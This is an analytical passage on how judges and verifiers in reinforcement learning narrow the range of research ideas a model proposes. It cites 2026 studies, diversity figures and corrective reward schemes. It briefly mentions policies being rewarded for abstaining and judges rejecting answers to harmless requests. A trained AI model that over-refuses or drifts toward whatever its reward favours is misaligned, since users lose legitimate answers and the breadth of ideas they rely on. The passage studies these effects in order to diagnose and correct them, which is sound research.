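A judge that scores one kind of research idea lower could plausibly teach a policy to stop proposing it. A policy can distinguish theoretical ideas at least as easily as questions about a former state. Suppose a judge compares equally good ideas and prefers the applied one to the theoretical one 60% of the time. In a group with two theoretical and six applied ideas, each theoretical idea wins 41% of its comparisons on average and each applied idea wins 53%. A lone theoretical idea in a group of applied ones wins 40%, so the penalty doesn't shrink as theoretical ideas become rare. GPT-4o mini tended to favour familiar topics when it compared conference papers, and a preference like that could have this effect.

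However, the experiments with capitals don't establish this. Those judges scored factual answers one at a time, and the policies could get half a point for abstaining. The damage also came mainly from strict thresholds, and a comparative judge has no threshold. But half of all verdicts in a round robin are losses, however good the ideas are, so a comparative judge may act more like a strict judge than a lenient one. Yue and Vance did look at one open-ended task, in which a policy could refuse requests, but they trained no policy on it because the judges' rejections of answers to harmless requests weren't concentrated in any category, which left no blind spot to test.

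### Fewer kinds of idea after training

The closest measurements for ideas come from *REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to propose improvements to software and machine-learning systems. The reward came from a verifier, a model that had learned from past changes to predict which proposals would work. One test used the public record of attempts to train a small language model faster. Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, a set of eight proposals covered 3.7 families of methods on average, and the largest family made up 42% of the proposals. Afterward, the figures were 3.0 families and 62%. In the paper's analysis of training, measures of method diversity changed by 18–29% while measures of wording changed by only 2–8%, so a check for repeated phrases would have missed most of the narrowing.

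The largest family's share rose from 49.1% to 58.8% and then 62.5% as the verifier's accuracy at ranking pairs rose from 55% to 67% and then 83%, so a poor verifier wasn't the cause of the concentration. Training with a judge that is right to prefer one family on average can still make the policy use the others too little.

A policy's range of ideas can narrow even without a model judge. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), the policy's reward was the measured result of running each idea. At the start, 51 of 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes to a training program, and after 68 rounds, 119 were. The average reward rose, but the best idea in each round did not get reliably better. The experiment used a single prompt, which probably made the narrowing worse. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports a milder shift, in which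 ideas about model training fell from 32.4% to 27.5% of the total. Those ideas tended to work less well, so the policy may simply have learned something useful.

In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to write research proposals, using model judges that scored each one for distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance. The trained agent spread its proposals more evenly over seven research approaches than the original model did, scoring 0.943 against 0.738 on a scale where 1 means an even spread. The gain doesn't come from the reward alone, because the agent could also search the literature, stage debates and challenge assumptions, while the original model wrote its proposals directly. The measure also covers proposals on many different topics, so an agent could score well and still offer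 much the same idea each time it was asked about one topic.

Zou and colleagues reduced the narrowing by lowering an idea's reward if its family usually scores well and raising it if the family usually scores badly. The best idea from each family in a group keeps its original reward. The largest family's share fell to 34%. In tests on a commercial recommendation system, the share of prompts with at least one working idea among the top three rose from 79% to 83%. The same correction could be applied to shares of wins, though it would also penalize a family that really is better.

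Yue and Vance's different remedy for factual questions is to drop the judge and reward the answer that appears in most of the untrained policy's own samples. This matched the answer key to within 0.2 points on average and preserved about nine in ten of the known capitals. It would be a poor choice for research ideas because it would reward whatever the policy already proposes most often.

Their advice to count a judge's rejections by kind before training is easier to adapt. A developer could sort the untrained policy's ideas by topic and method, compare how often the judge prefers each kind, and check after training which kinds have become rare. To show that the judge caused a decline, the developer would need a second training run with the judge's verdicts on one kind of idea reversed. Nobody has yet reported such an experiment.
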